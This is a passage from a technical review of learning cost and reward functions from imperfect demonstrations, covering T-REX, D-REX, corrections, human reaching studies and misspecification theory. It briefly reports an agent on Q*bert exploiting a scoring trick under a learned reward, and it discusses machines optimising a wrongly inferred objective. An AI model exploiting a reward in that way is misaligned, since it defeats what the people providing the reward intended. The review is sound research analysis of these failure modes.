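| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

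T-REX outperformed the best demonstration in every case except the last. Brown and colleagues had added a fixed penalty on joint torques by hand, so the network only had to learn the rest of the cost.

They also checked the learned reward itself by comparing its predicted totals with the true totals for trajectories outside T-REX's training data, including some much better than the demonstrations. The two agreed well for HalfCheetah and Hopper, and less well for Ant. This is stronger evidence than the distances, but it covers only the kinds of movement that a learning agent produces.

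The time-ranked column uses the order in which the agent produced the trajectories, on the assumption that the agent improved with practice. This is convenient for recordings of people because they don't have to rank anything, but it can fail when someone settles on a worse solution. In Ganesh and colleagues' wrist task, some participants used the relaxed solution first and the tense one later. Ranking their trials by time would place the tense solution highest and suggest that they prefer effort.

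Ordinary mistakes in the ranking do less harm. T-REX still worked on Hopper with up to about 15 percent of the pairs in the wrong order. Online workers who compared videos of Atari games agreed with the true scores on 59 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game. With their rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. It learned almost nothing in the racing game Enduro, where the workers' rankings were least accurate.

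*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes a problem that can arise when rankings are combined with ordinary demonstrations. Suppose the data contain an excellent demonstration and a mediocre one, and the robot's own behaviour is worse than both. A fit could assign a cost of 0 to the excellent demonstration, 10 to the mediocre one and 5 to the robot's behaviour. These costs rank the two demonstrations correctly, and they also satisfy a model that requires only that at least one demonstration beat the robot's behaviour. But if the robot tries the mediocre behaviour, which would be an improvement, the fitted cost rises from 5 to 10, so the robot returns to its original behaviour. If the excellent behaviour is too hard to find by small steps, the robot stays with its original behaviour.

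### Why beating the demonstrator is a weak test

In the driving example, a planner that knows all four roads picks the undiscovered one under any positive weights, so it would beat all three demonstrated drives even if its risk weight were 100 times too large. When the demonstrations are bad enough, a crude cost function is sufficient to outperform them. The error in the risk weight would show up only in a choice between a short, risky road and a long, safe one.

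Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a condition that makes this precise. Let $\delta$ be how far the demonstrator's expected score is below the best possible one, $e$ the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. If the features are weighted so that the absolute weights add up to at most 1, the learned behaviour is certain to beat the demonstrator when

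$$\delta > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the average discounted features of the learned behaviour and those of the truly best behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.01 per state, the last term is 2. Even if $\epsilon_\Phi$ is zero, the guarantee covers only demonstrators who fall short by more than 2. It is therefore easiest to satisfy when the demonstrator is poor.

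T-REX's results on the game Q\*bert show that a high final score can be poor evidence that the learned reward is accurate. The learned reward predicted the true scores poorly, but the agent trained on it scored 32,346, about 40 times the score of the best demonstration. The agent had found a trick, absent from the demonstrations, for scoring points repeatedly.

Brown, Goo and Niekum also estimate how many comparisons it takes to narrow down the cost. If each comparison cuts the set of possible weights at random, it removes about half of the remaining wrong weights, so seven comparisons remove 99 percent. Real comparisons are less informative, because similar trajectories produce similar inequalities and some comparisons, like D against F, remove nothing.

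### Making a ranking by adding noise

The same paper introduced Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which needs no human ranking. D-REX first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations. It then runs this policy at many noise levels $\epsilon$, replacing the policy's action at each step with a random one with probability $\epsilon$. It ranks the resulting trajectories from least to most noisy and fits a cost as T-REX does. Features that become more common as noise increases then look costly, and those that become less common look desirable.

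This works if the demonstrator is better than random and more noise means worse behaviour. Brown and colleagues support the assumption with a simplified proof. If the copied policy picks the single best action with probability $b$ in every state, and there are many possible actions, the expected share of wrong actions is

$$1 - b(1 - \epsilon)$$

For $b = 0.6$, the share rises from 40 percent without noise to 70 percent at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 100 percent at $\epsilon = 1$. But the proof counts wrong actions without measuring how bad they are, and it treats the states along a trajectory as independent. A further result allows errors to compound, but it only gives an upper bound on the loss, so a rise in the bound doesn't prove that the loss rises.

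A poor local optimum can break the assumption. Suppose a copied policy leads a robot into a corner and keeps it there for 100 steps, at a cost of 1 per step. Each random action has a 10 percent chance of freeing the robot. Once free, it goes straight to its goal, and every later random action costs 1.2.

| Noise level $\epsilon$ | Average steps in the corner | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
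| 0.1 | 63 | 68 |
| 0.3 | 32 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 68 |
| 1 | 10 | 118 |

The demonstrator performs better than random, as D-REX requires, but it performs even better with moderate noise. Ranking the five levels by noise puts four of the ten pairs (40 percent) in the wrong order, well above the 15 percent that T-REX tolerated on Hopper. The errors are also systematic. Time in the corner falls steadily as noise increases, so D-REX would fit a cost that favors the corner or, at best, is neutral toward it, and that cost would give a planner no incentive to leave.

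Brown and colleagues ran into a mild version of this in their experiments. In most Atari games, the copied policy got stuck without noise; in Breakout, for example, it might never release a new ball after losing one. They therefore set the lowest noise level to 2 percent and added recordings of an agent doing nothing as the worst demonstrations.

A demonstrator at a local optimum can do worse than random. In the double well with a tilt of $\theta = 1$, the shallower minimum is at 0.838 and costs 0.93, while a random action between $-1.5$ and 1.5 costs 0.51 on average. The demonstrator's action would cost less than the random average only if the tilt were below about 0.51, half its true value.

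### Testing noise rankings on simulated robots

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX with a single 1,000-step demonstration from a partly trained agent and compared it with GAIL, which imitates the demonstrations without ranking them. The table shows the true scores, where higher is better.

| Robot | Best demonstration | D-REX | Copied policy | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 |
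| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 |

The D-REX figures are the best of three training runs. On HalfCheetah, the ranking seems to have helped a great deal. On Hopper, GAIL beat the demonstration by more than D-REX did, so D-REX's success there is little evidence that noise revealed the right cost. On most tasks, D-REX's predictions of total reward on unseen trajectories correlated fairly strongly with the true values, a comparison also made for T-REX.

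Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, found a different fault in D-REX, which uses only the order of the noise levels and not the distances between them. With three trajectories, D-REX's loss is lowest when the middle one's total predicted reward is halfway between the other two, whether the middle noise level is 50 percent or 1 percent. In ten simulated tasks, the true score changed slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as noise increased. An S-shaped curve accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in scores on average, compared with 81.2 percent under D-REX's assumption.

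Their method, self-supervised reward regression, begins with an ordinary inverse method that provides a rough reward and a policy. It adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting trajectories with the rough reward, and fits an S-curve $\sigma(\eta)$ to the scores at each noise level $\eta$. It then trains a new reward $R_\theta$ to minimise the average of

$$\Big(\sum_t R_\theta(x_t, u_t) - \sigma(\eta)\Big)^2$$

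The curve smooths out errors in the rough reward. Chen and colleagues also added noise when training the rough reward, because otherwise it would be unreliable on noisy trajectories.

They report that their learned reward had a correlation with the true reward of 0.94 on HalfCheetah, 0.94 on Hopper and 0.97 on Ant. For D-REX, their results section lists correlations of 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62, although their introduction gives 0.80 for Hopper. Policies trained on their reward improved on the demonstrations by 163, 192 and 141 percent in the same three environments, compared with 49, 89 and 39 percent for D-REX. So another group also found that D-REX could outperform its demonstrations, but that it recovered the reward less reliably.

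These results don't show what happens at a poor local optimum. Chen and colleagues measured the S-curve by adding noise to policies trained on the true reward, and noise can do little to improve such policies. An S-curve only rises or only falls, so it can't describe the robot in the corner, whose cost falls and then rises as noise increases. The rough reward would probably also be high in the corner, because it comes from a method that assumes the demonstrations are nearly optimal.

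A real robot also used the method to learn a table tennis stroke from a person's demonstrations, and returned the ball 32 percent faster with 40 percent more topspin. This experiment tested the resulting behaviour, but not whether the player would have traded accuracy for speed in the same way.

Later papers are more cautious about noise. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that noise does more or less damage depending on whether it hits a critical moment, and that random noise produces only some kinds of bad behaviour. For example, random steering would rarely reproduce the consistent mistake of a driver who brakes too late on every bend. They replaced random noise with more systematic ways of degrading behaviour, and obtained equal or better correlations with the true reward. *Imitating the Imperfect*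 (2026) also warns that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in complex domains, and instead infers different levels of expertise from mixed data.

### Failures and labelled mistakes

A demonstration labelled as a failure gives information about what to avoid. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson extended the maximum entropy method to use such labels in 2016. According to the T-REX paper, their method searches for behaviour whose average features match those of the successful demonstrations but not those of the failed ones. If successful and failed drives are equally long but the failed ones are riskier, the method raises the weight on risk. It requires known features and someone to label the demonstrations, and it must solve the forward problem repeatedly.

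Lee, Choi and Oh, in *Inverse Optimal Control from Demonstrations with Mixed Qualities*, avoid the repeated planning. They assume dynamics of the form $\dot x = F(x) + G(x)u$ and a cost of $\frac{1}{2}u^\top R u$ on actions, plus an unknown cost on states. If $V(x)$ is the cost still to come from state $x$, the optimal action is

$$u^*(x) = -R^{-1} G(x)^\top \nabla V(x)$$

Each good action therefore gives information about the slope of $V$. The method fits a neural network for $V$ so that $u^*$ matches the recorded actions in the good demonstrations. For a bad demonstration, it instead adds a penalty of

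$$\max\big(0,\; m - \lVert u - u^*(x) \rVert^2\big)$$

which is zero only if the recorded action differs enough from the optimal one. Once $V$ is known, the cost on states follows from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. The effort weights in $R$ have to be fixed in advance.

A bad action is much less informative than a good one. If $m = 4$, a good action of $-2$ fixes the optimal action at $-2$, while a bad action of 1 implies only that the optimal action is below $-1$ or above 3. The two separate ranges also make the problem nonconvex.

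Labelling a whole demonstration as suboptimal can mislead when only one decision was wrong. The habitual commuter takes the wrong road but steers correctly along it, swinging around hazards by 1 on average. If we labelled the whole trip as bad and required the optimal swing to differ from this average by at least 0.5, the ratio of risk weight to length weight would have to be at most 1/3 or at least 3, which excludes the true ratio of 1. A trip in a poor basin may consist almost entirely of actions that are right for that basin, so the label should apply only to the choice of basin.

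Lee and colleagues chose their bad examples to avoid this. For a simulated pendulum, they reversed the optimal torque. For Hopper and a two-legged walker, they used only the last five steps before a random policy made the robot fall. On the pendulum, replacing 5 or 10 percent of the good data with bad data improved the results, and the 5 percent mix reached expert performance with the least data. When 30 percent of the data was bad, the method did worse on both robots than a method that used only good demonstrations. Lee and colleagues attribute this to having too few good demonstrations left.

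In the robot experiments, the bad data also helped to train a model of the unknown dynamics, so the improvement may not come from a better cost function. Lee and colleagues compared only the resulting controllers' scores, even for the pendulum, where they knew the true cost function and could have compared it with the inferred one.

### Corrections by hand

A person can also show what they want by pushing a robot while it moves, even if they couldn't demonstrate the whole task. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues developed this idea for robot arms in 2017. The push implies that the new path is better than the planned one, but not that it is the best path.

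Suppose a robot plans a path of length 10 and risk 4, and a person pushes it onto one of length 11 and risk 2. The correction implies

$$11w_L + 2w_R < 10w_L + 4w_R \;\Longrightarrow\; w_R > 0.5\,w_L$$

A simple way to learn from it is to move the weights against the change in features:

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\big(\Phi(\text{corrected}) - \Phi(\text{planned})\big)$$

If the robot's weights start at 1 on length and 0.2 on risk, one correction with a step size of $\alpha = 0.1$ changes them to 0.9 and 0.4. The ratio is still too low, so the robot may plan a similar path and need another push. A second, identical correction changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.6, which satisfy the inequality.

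Levine and Koltun's method assumes that the slope of the cost at the demonstration is close to zero. A correction, by contrast, is useful because it shows a direction in which the cost falls. This information is still local, because a person can usually push the robot's arm only a short way. For example, pushes that move a robot further to the right of a cup don't reveal that the person would have preferred the left. A clumsy push can also change features by accident. If it tilts a mug while moving it away from a laptop, the update would treat the tilt as intended.

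### Estimating how expert each person is

When several people share a cost but differ in skill, one can give each person $k$ a separate scale $\beta_k$:

$$P_k(u) \propto e^{-\beta_k C(u)}$$

Fitting the scales and the cost together gives more influence to demonstrators with high scales. In 2022, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues introduced ILEED, a method for estimating expertise in imitation learning. Beliaev and Pedarsani extended the approach to inverse reinforcement learning in 2025 with IRLEED.

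The plain version with one scale per person measures consistency, not skill. Suppose three people reach equally often for a button 10 centimetres away. Two are careless, and their reaches average 10 with a variance of 1. The third habitually stops short, averaging 8 with a variance of 0.04. Fitting one target position and three scales by maximum likelihood puts the target at 8.03 and makes the third person's scale more than 100 times as large as the others', so the person aiming at the wrong place looks like the expert. Adding another careless person who aims correctly moves the estimate to 9.8, because the fit then makes the third person the outlier.

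The method therefore works best when most people aim correctly or people make different mistakes. If everyone takes the same poor route, estimating their relative skill will not show that a better route exists.

### Using known bounds on suboptimality

A researcher who knows roughly how much worse than optimal each person is can use that instead of estimating skill. Earlier, a bound of 3 on the commuter's excess cost gave $w_R \ge 4w_L - 3$, and the same driver's optimal trip to the shops gave $w_R \le 2w_L$. If the length weight is 1, the risk weight is therefore between 1 and 2. This narrow range contains the true weight, whereas treating both trips as optimal left only the all-zero weights.

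The bound has to be right, though. If we assumed the commuter was within 2 of optimal, the only remaining risk weight would be 2, twice the true value. The answer would look precise and give no sign of error. With a bound of 1, no weight would fit, which would at least reveal the mistake.

Poiani and colleagues showed in 2024 that demonstrators with known bounds on their suboptimality reduce the set of possible rewards, but they assumed one demonstrator was optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* removes that requirement. Its method keeps every reward compatible with all the bounds. The paper proves that the best behaviour can be nearly optimal under the remaining rewards, even if nobody demonstrated it, provided the demonstrators together cover enough of the task.

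A test on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals illustrates this. Each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The test measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the learned reward, so zero would be perfect.

| Demonstrators | Method using bounds | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The maximum entropy model hardly improved, because it treats common behaviour as good and most of the 20 people ignored any given portal. A ranking wouldn't help either if all 20 were equally good overall. The paper also constructs cases in which data from nearly optimal demonstrators would be enough for the method based on bounds, but maximum entropy and ranking methods stay wrong by a fixed amount.

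Many rewards satisfy the bounds, including a constant one, so the method picks the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor policy. If the bounds are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. It tested the learned reward more directly than the robot studies did, but on a grid task and a language-model task, neither of which involves continuous control.

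### Learning how behaviour relates to goals

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) drops the assumption that demonstrators are good at the task. It trains a model on behaviour paired with known rewards, then uses it to infer the reward behind new behaviour. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, people's gestures can be useful even if they never pick anything up. The method achieved a normalised closeness to the goal of 0.82 from movements that only reached towards the goal, compared with 0.90 for an agent trained on the true reward and zero or less for every imitation method.

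A demonstrator's goal can be inferred from arbitrarily bad behaviour as long as different goals lead to different behaviour. If someone always covers 80 percent of the distance to a button, a reach of 8 centimetres means the button is 10 centimetres away. The method did substantially better with consistent errors like this than with noisy ones, although it still worked with a single noisy demonstration. It did worse when the reward combined precise guidance with a large, sudden bonus for success, which was hard for the model to fit.

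The method needs known rewards for the training examples, which researchers usually lack. Experimenters can set the goal of a reach by telling a participant where to aim, but they can't as easily set how much the participant minds effort. Even with perfect training data, some behaviour would remain uninformative. If a commuter would take the same road whatever the relative importance of length and risk, the model can't infer from the choice of road how the commuter weighs them.

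## What movement can reveal about a person's objectives

An experimenter can tell a participant where to reach, but can't set or look up how much the participant minds effort. Researchers who fit cost functions to human movement therefore mostly check whether the fitted function reproduces the recordings. This is useful, but two people with different objectives can move in the same way, and the objective inferred from one person's movement can depend on how we assume they plan.

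### Costs fitted to human reaching

Berret and colleagues used a bilevel method to find their mixture of mechanical work and joint acceleration. For each of the 20 participants, they searched for the weights on eight candidate costs that brought the optimal movements closest to the participant's average hand path from each starting posture. The method therefore assumes that the average path is optimal. Their solver guaranteed only a local optimum, but they also searched more widely over endpoints by computing the lowest cost of reaching points every 3 centimetres along the bar.

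On average, work made up about 40 percent of the fitted total cost and joint smoothness about 35 percent. Berret and colleagues then used the same two weights for everyone, in a ratio of 10 to 1, and compared this mixture with each single cost. Acceleration alone predicted paths that bent the wrong way from some postures, and work alone predicted paths that bent too much. The mixture got the curvature about right and came closest to the recorded paths overall, but its average error in predicting where people touched the bar was about 8 centimetres, compared with 5 for acceleration alone.

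The mixture reproduces these reaches better than any single candidate cost. The choice of costs and their ratio came from the same reaches, so this isn't an independent test. However, Berret and colleagues report that the mixture also predicted reaches to fixed points well.

The fitted costs for two participants gave no weight to work. Both had touched very different parts of the bar from trial to trial, and Berret and colleagues conclude that they weren't minimising the same cost as the others. But the missing weight could also be an artefact of averaging, because the average of widely scattered reaches may be a path that nobody intended, as with the walkers on either side of the pillar. The size of the error wouldn't have singled these two out, since their fits were off by 6.1 and 6.2 centimetres and another participant's by 6.5.

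Mehrdad and colleagues reanalysed data from two of these participants in 2025 and let the weights change during the reach. Their method compares the recordings with movements from a local planner, so it assumes people move close to an optimum this planner can find. They trained on ten reaches per posture from one person, and tested on that person's other ten and on 20 from the second person. The table shows the average joint-angle error in degrees.

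| Weights | Training reaches | Same person, new reaches | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set | 10.4 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| Six segments | 6.4 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Eight segments | 5.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

The improvement on new reaches shows that the changing weights capture something repeatable. Using eight segments instead of six improved the results for the first person but not the second, which may be a sign of overfitting. With seven features, eight segments and separate fits for five postures, there are 280 weights, compared with 35 without segments. The second person did the same task from the same starting postures, so the test doesn't cover other tasks or postures.

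Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether one set of time-varying cost weights could fit everyone's movements. They fitted the weights to 75 reaches, one per posture from each of 15 people. The optimality assumption is the same as in 2025, but they also assumed that everyone shares the same cost function. They report an average error of 11.17 degrees, 28 percent lower than the 15.44 degrees for Berret's fixed weights.

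That average is doubtful. The errors for the five postures are 7.8, 11.2, 18.0, 10.9 and 14.8 degrees, which average about 12.5. The overall figures are also identical to the paper's figures for posture 5 in a different analysis, so this is probably a copying error. Averaging across the postures for both methods gives a reduction of about 20 percent.

Some of the remaining improvement may not come from letting the weights change. Berret and colleagues fitted their weights to hand paths, while the 2026 study fitted its weights to joint angles and velocities and then scored both on joint angles. A fairer comparison would use fixed weights that were also fitted to joint angles and velocities. All 15 people contributed training data, so the study shows that one cost can describe this group reasonably well, but it doesn't test that cost on new people or a new task.

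The two groups analysed the same recordings but disagree about what people minimise. Berret and colleagues found that mechanical work mattered most, while Mehrdad and colleagues found that joint acceleration dominated and mechanical work hardly mattered. The 2026 paper suggests that the way the weights were normalised may explain this difference. It also argues that when errors are as large as Berret's, many combinations of costs "can yield equally poor fits to the data". An average error of 12.5 degrees is smaller, but not by enough to remove that concern.

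### Do the weights change, or is the model wrong?

People could well care about different things at different moments, such as speed at the start of a reach and accuracy at the end. But slowing down near the target is weak evidence for this, because minimizing a fixed cost on jerk also produces a smooth rise and fall in speed.

Weights that vary freely can also compensate for errors in the model of the person. The 2026 study used a new set of seven weights for every two time samples, so a reach with 70 samples has 245 weights to fit 140 joint angles. A fit to one person and one posture is therefore very flexible. The shared cost is much more constrained because the same weights have to work for five postures and 15 people. However, sharing the weights won't reveal an error if all 15 people depart from the model in the same way.

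Suppose a person's hand is 10 centimetres from a target and moves towards it in two steps, $u_1$ and $u_2$. Each step has an effort cost of $\frac{0.1}{2}u^2$, and the cost of missing is half the square of the final distance from the target. Each step has random error with a standard deviation of half its intended size, and the person sees the result of the first step before making the second. The best plan is to move 6.1 centimetres and then, on average, 2.9. The first step is larger because the person can still correct an error in it.

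An analyst who leaves out the noise and assumes a fixed effort weight will predict two equal moves, whatever the weight. The closest fit is 4.5 and 4.5. If the effort weight can differ between the moves, the noise-free optimum satisfies

$$r_1 u_1 = r_2 u_2 = 10 - u_1 - u_2$$

The right-hand side is about 1.0, so the analyst infers $r_1 = 0.16$ and $r_2 = 0.35$. The fit is now perfect, but the person seems to mind effort about twice as much at the end as at the start, although their true weight was 0.1 throughout.

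Berret's data contain a similar pattern. People sped up during the first 42 percent of the movement and slowed down for the rest, and the fixed mixture always predicted too short a slowing phase. Time-varying weights can correct this error whether the cause is a changing objective, noise or slow muscles. Mehrdad and colleagues partly attribute the high acceleration weights at the start and end to the need to limit signal-dependent noise. If they are right, some of the variation in the weights belongs in the noise model rather than in the person's objective.

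### Splitting behaviour into preferences and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that we can't infer both what a person wants and how well they plan from behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

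For example, someone who always passes a cup on the right could be

- a good planner who prefers the right,
- a creature of habit who would be better off on the left,
- a perfectly bad planner who does the opposite of what they want, or
- a planner who ignores costs and has no preferences at all.

Choosing the simplest explanation, the usual reply, doesn't identify a person's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together. Any such program already determines the behaviour, so a few extra lines can turn it into a planner that outputs this behaviour and ignores the reward. This explanation is therefore about as short as the shortest one. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only two minus signs, so a reward and its opposite are also about equally simple. Watching the person in more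 situations doesn't help, because the reversed pair predicts the same behaviour in all of them.

The proofs assume discrete states, a finite number of actions, a person who always does the same thing in the same state, and an observer who knows this behaviour perfectly. They also depend on a "reasonable" programming language, in which the extra lines are short. The further claim that the explanation we would consider sensible is more complex than the empty ones is a conjecture.

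The main constructions also apply to continuous movement. Minimising $C$ and maximising $-C$ produce the same reach, whether or not the torques are continuous. To measure program length, we would have to round the movement to finite precision.

Armstrong and Mindermann also use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that acting under this uncertainty can lead to at least half of the worst possible loss. A short argument gives the same bound for continuous movement. A robot that makes movement $u$ has a loss of $C(u) - C_{\min}$ if the person's cost is $C$, and $C_{\max} - C(u)$ if it is $-C$. The two losses add up to $C_{\max} - C_{\min}$, so at least one of them is half of the full range or more. This requires only that $C$ has a maximum and a minimum.

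In practice, inverse optimal control rules out the reversed cost by requiring $w_k \ge 0$. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of constraint a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what people want or what counts as rational that observation alone can't supply. The assumption is easy to accept for effort, since few people tire themselves out for its own sake. But it doesn't help distinguish a habit from a preference, because both explanations can have positive weights.

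### Which mistakes about the demonstrator do no harm

Most methods choose a planner in advance, and that choice may be slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyzes the consequences for three common models. The first assumes exact optimality. The second, the Boltzmann-rational model, makes an action more likely the better its best continuation is, with a scale $\beta$. The third is the maximum causal entropy model.

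An inferred reward can be judged by two standards. The weaker one requires it to have the same best behaviour as the true reward, and the stronger one requires it to rank all possible behaviours in the same order as the true reward does.

| Model assumed | When the best behaviour is right | When the whole ranking is right |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | Only if the model is right and the person shows every optimal action | Not guaranteed even if the model is right |
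| Boltzmann-rational | If the person takes the best actions most often in every state, and every action sometimes | If at most the scale $\beta$ is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If at most the weight on randomness is wrong |

The theorems assume finite sets of states and actions and unlimited data, but the results for exact optimality carry over easily to continuous movement. If someone's movement isn't optimal under their true cost, any cost that makes it optimal has the wrong optimum. The tolerance for a wrong $\beta$ also carries over, since multiplying a cost by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks movements.

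In the earlier example, endpoint noise changed the fitted weights from 4 and 1 to 2 and 0.8. Hitting the target is best under both sets of weights, so the inferred cost meets the weaker standard. It fails the stronger one because the two sets can rank a small sideways miss and a larger miss in depth differently. This difference would not affect a robot that always hits the target.

The Boltzmann result is harder to carry over to continuous actions, because each individual action has probability zero. We could require the probability density to peak at the best action, but the location of the peak depends on the scale used to measure the action. Suppose someone aims for the best distance, 8 centimetres, and their reach is multiplied by a random factor whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5. The density of the distance peaks at 6.2 centimetres, while the density of its logarithm peaks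 at the logarithm of 8, so the person would pass the test only on the logarithmic scale. The habitual commuter fails it on any scale, because the road they take most often isn't the best one.

Skalse and Abate also show that none of the three models is robust to wrong dynamics or a wrong discount factor if the inferred reward must lead to exactly the same best behaviour as the true one. This matters for studies of human arms, which take limb masses from standard tables and so may have the dynamics slightly wrong. However, Skalse and Abate expect small errors in the dynamics to cause only small errors in behaviour, and they note that restricting the set of rewards can remove the problem cases. A cost built from seven features is restricted in this way, although nobody has shown that these particular features remove the problem cases.

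### How large the error can get

A small mistake in the model of a person could still cause a large error in the inferred reward. But *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives conditions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error, so that better models lead to better rewards. The paper supports this with tests on discrete and continuous control tasks, using both simulated and human data.

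One of the conditions is strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the likelihood falls at some minimum rate as the reward parameters move away from their best values. How much this limits the error in the fitted weights depends on the features. In the earlier example with two similar features, the best action was 0.50 under one and 0.51 under the other. If the person overshoots by 0.005 for a reason the model leaves out, each fitted weight is off by 0.5. If the best actions were 0 and 1 instead, each weight would be off by only 0.005. The error is proportional to the overshoot in both cases, but it is 100 times larger with the similar features. If both features favour the same action, no bound holds.

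Under the maximum entropy model, this rate is the smallest variance of any weighted combination of the features, so an experimenter can estimate it before collecting data. Joint acceleration and joint jerk are probably hard to distinguish, which is why Berret and colleagues draw conclusions only about "joint smoothness" in general.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude more pessimistically that very mild mistakes in the assumed model of the demonstrator can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have, and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often strong log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the plain distance between two rewards. Multiplying a reward by 100 moves it far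 from the original without changing which behaviour it favours, and two rewards close to zero are near each other but can favour opposite behaviour.

Their own measure removes from both rewards everything that can't affect the ranking of behaviours, then scales the rewards to the same length and takes half the distance between them. It is 0 if the rewards rank all behaviours identically and 1 if they are exact opposites. Like their earlier work, the analysis assumes a finite number of states and actions.

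A tiny mistake can produce an error of 1. Suppose a driver with no strong preference would take road A on 50.1 percent of days, but a small bias that the model ignores lowers this to 49.9 percent. A Boltzmann-rational fit then gives a slight preference for B, which after scaling is the exact opposite of a slight preference for A. How serious this is depends on how the inferred reward is used. The driver would hardly care which road a car took, but a machine that optimises the inferred reward would take B every time. The same reversal can happen with any continuous movement where two routes are almost equally good.

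*Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, simulated people with known biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, in random decision problems and a driving task. Assuming Boltzmann rationality when the person had a different bias made inference much worse, but in many cases it was enough to assume the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems, which concern guarantees that hold in every case, while the simulations measure how well inference usually works.

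Chan and colleagues also found that an irrational person can reveal more than a rational one, if we know how they are irrational. For example, if someone always takes the better of two roads, we learn only which road is better, but if they sometimes take the worse one, we can also infer how much worse it is from how often they take it. This suggests that models of continuous movement should include the kind of error people make, such as noise that grows with the motor command, even if the exact size of the error is uncertain.

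### Is a cost that predicts movement enough?

A cost function that predicts movement is enough for some purposes, even if it isn't the person's true objective. A robot that hands tools to a worker needs to know where the worker's hand will be in half a second, whether the worker moves it there out of preference or habit. Mehrdad and colleagues have uses like this in mind, along with generating human-like motion for robots. A predictive cost can also be tested directly. Someone who insists on the true objective has to explain what evidence could confirm it, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that this is a serious question.

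The actual objective matters when a machine will optimise the inferred cost. The machine may have a stronger arm, search more routes or work in a different place, and it will then choose movements that no person has ever made. The recordings contain no direct evidence about those movements, so a good fit gives little assurance that the cost is right for them. Skalse and Abate also distinguish imitating someone from finding out what they want. They prove that none of the standard models can guarantee the right behaviour once the dynamics change, even if the model of the person is perfect.

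A case with one moving hand shows why. Suppose someone moves a hand of mass $m$ over a distance $D$ and chooses the duration $T$. They want to finish soon, but they also dislike either acceleration or force, and we don't know which. The smoothest movement from rest to rest has a total squared acceleration of $12D^2/T^3$, and the total squared force is $m^2$ times that. The two possible costs are

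$$T + 12\,w_a \frac{D^2}{T^3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad T + 12\,w_f \frac{m^2 D^2}{T^3}$$

With $m = 1$ kilogram and $w_a = w_f$, the two objectives are identical for every distance and duration, so recordings of movements with an empty hand cannot distinguish them, however many there are.

Now the person has to move a 3-kilogram jug, so the total mass is 4 kilograms. Suppose the empty-handed movement took 0.7 seconds. Under the acceleration cost, the best duration is still 0.7 seconds, and the peak force is four times as large as before. Under the force cost, the best duration is 1.4 seconds, and the peak force is unchanged. If the person minds force and a machine guiding their arm optimises acceleration, the cost to the person is 4.43 instead of 1.87. If the person minds acceleration and the machine optimises force, the movement is needlessly slow, and the cost is 1.43 instead of 0.93.

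Real data can be almost as ambiguous. In *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, a cost function based purely on the geometry of the movement missed the recorded paths by 6.2 centimetres on average, while a mixture that could also include torque and energy missed them by 5.5, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Either cost function would be adequate for predicting more of the same reaches, but they could lead to quite different advice about handling a heavy load.

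How much of a person's objective a machine needs to learn depends on how much its conditions will differ from the recorded ones. It needs only the part that affects its choices in the situations it will meet, but a fit to the recordings can't show which part that is.

### Tests that separate the explanations

An experimenter who can change the task has better options than a closer fit.

One way to learn about a person's objectives is to push their hand slightly during a reach. The size of the correction shows how much they mind the deviation. In Berret's data, the endpoints varied three times as much along the bar as towards and away from it. Perhaps people didn't care where they touched the bar, or perhaps their arms were noisier in that direction. If people correct a push away from the bar but not an equal push along it, indifference is the better explanation.

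A larger push can move the hand into the basin of another local optimum. Suppose someone who always passes a cup on the right is pushed to the left early in the reach. A person who improves the movement locally should continue past the cup on the left, while someone following a fixed plan should return to the right even if the way back is long. Someone who prefers the right should return only when the preference outweighs the extra effort, so the experimenter can vary the size of the push to find the point at which they stop returning. These reaches last about 0.7 seconds, so the push has to come early enough to leave time to respond.

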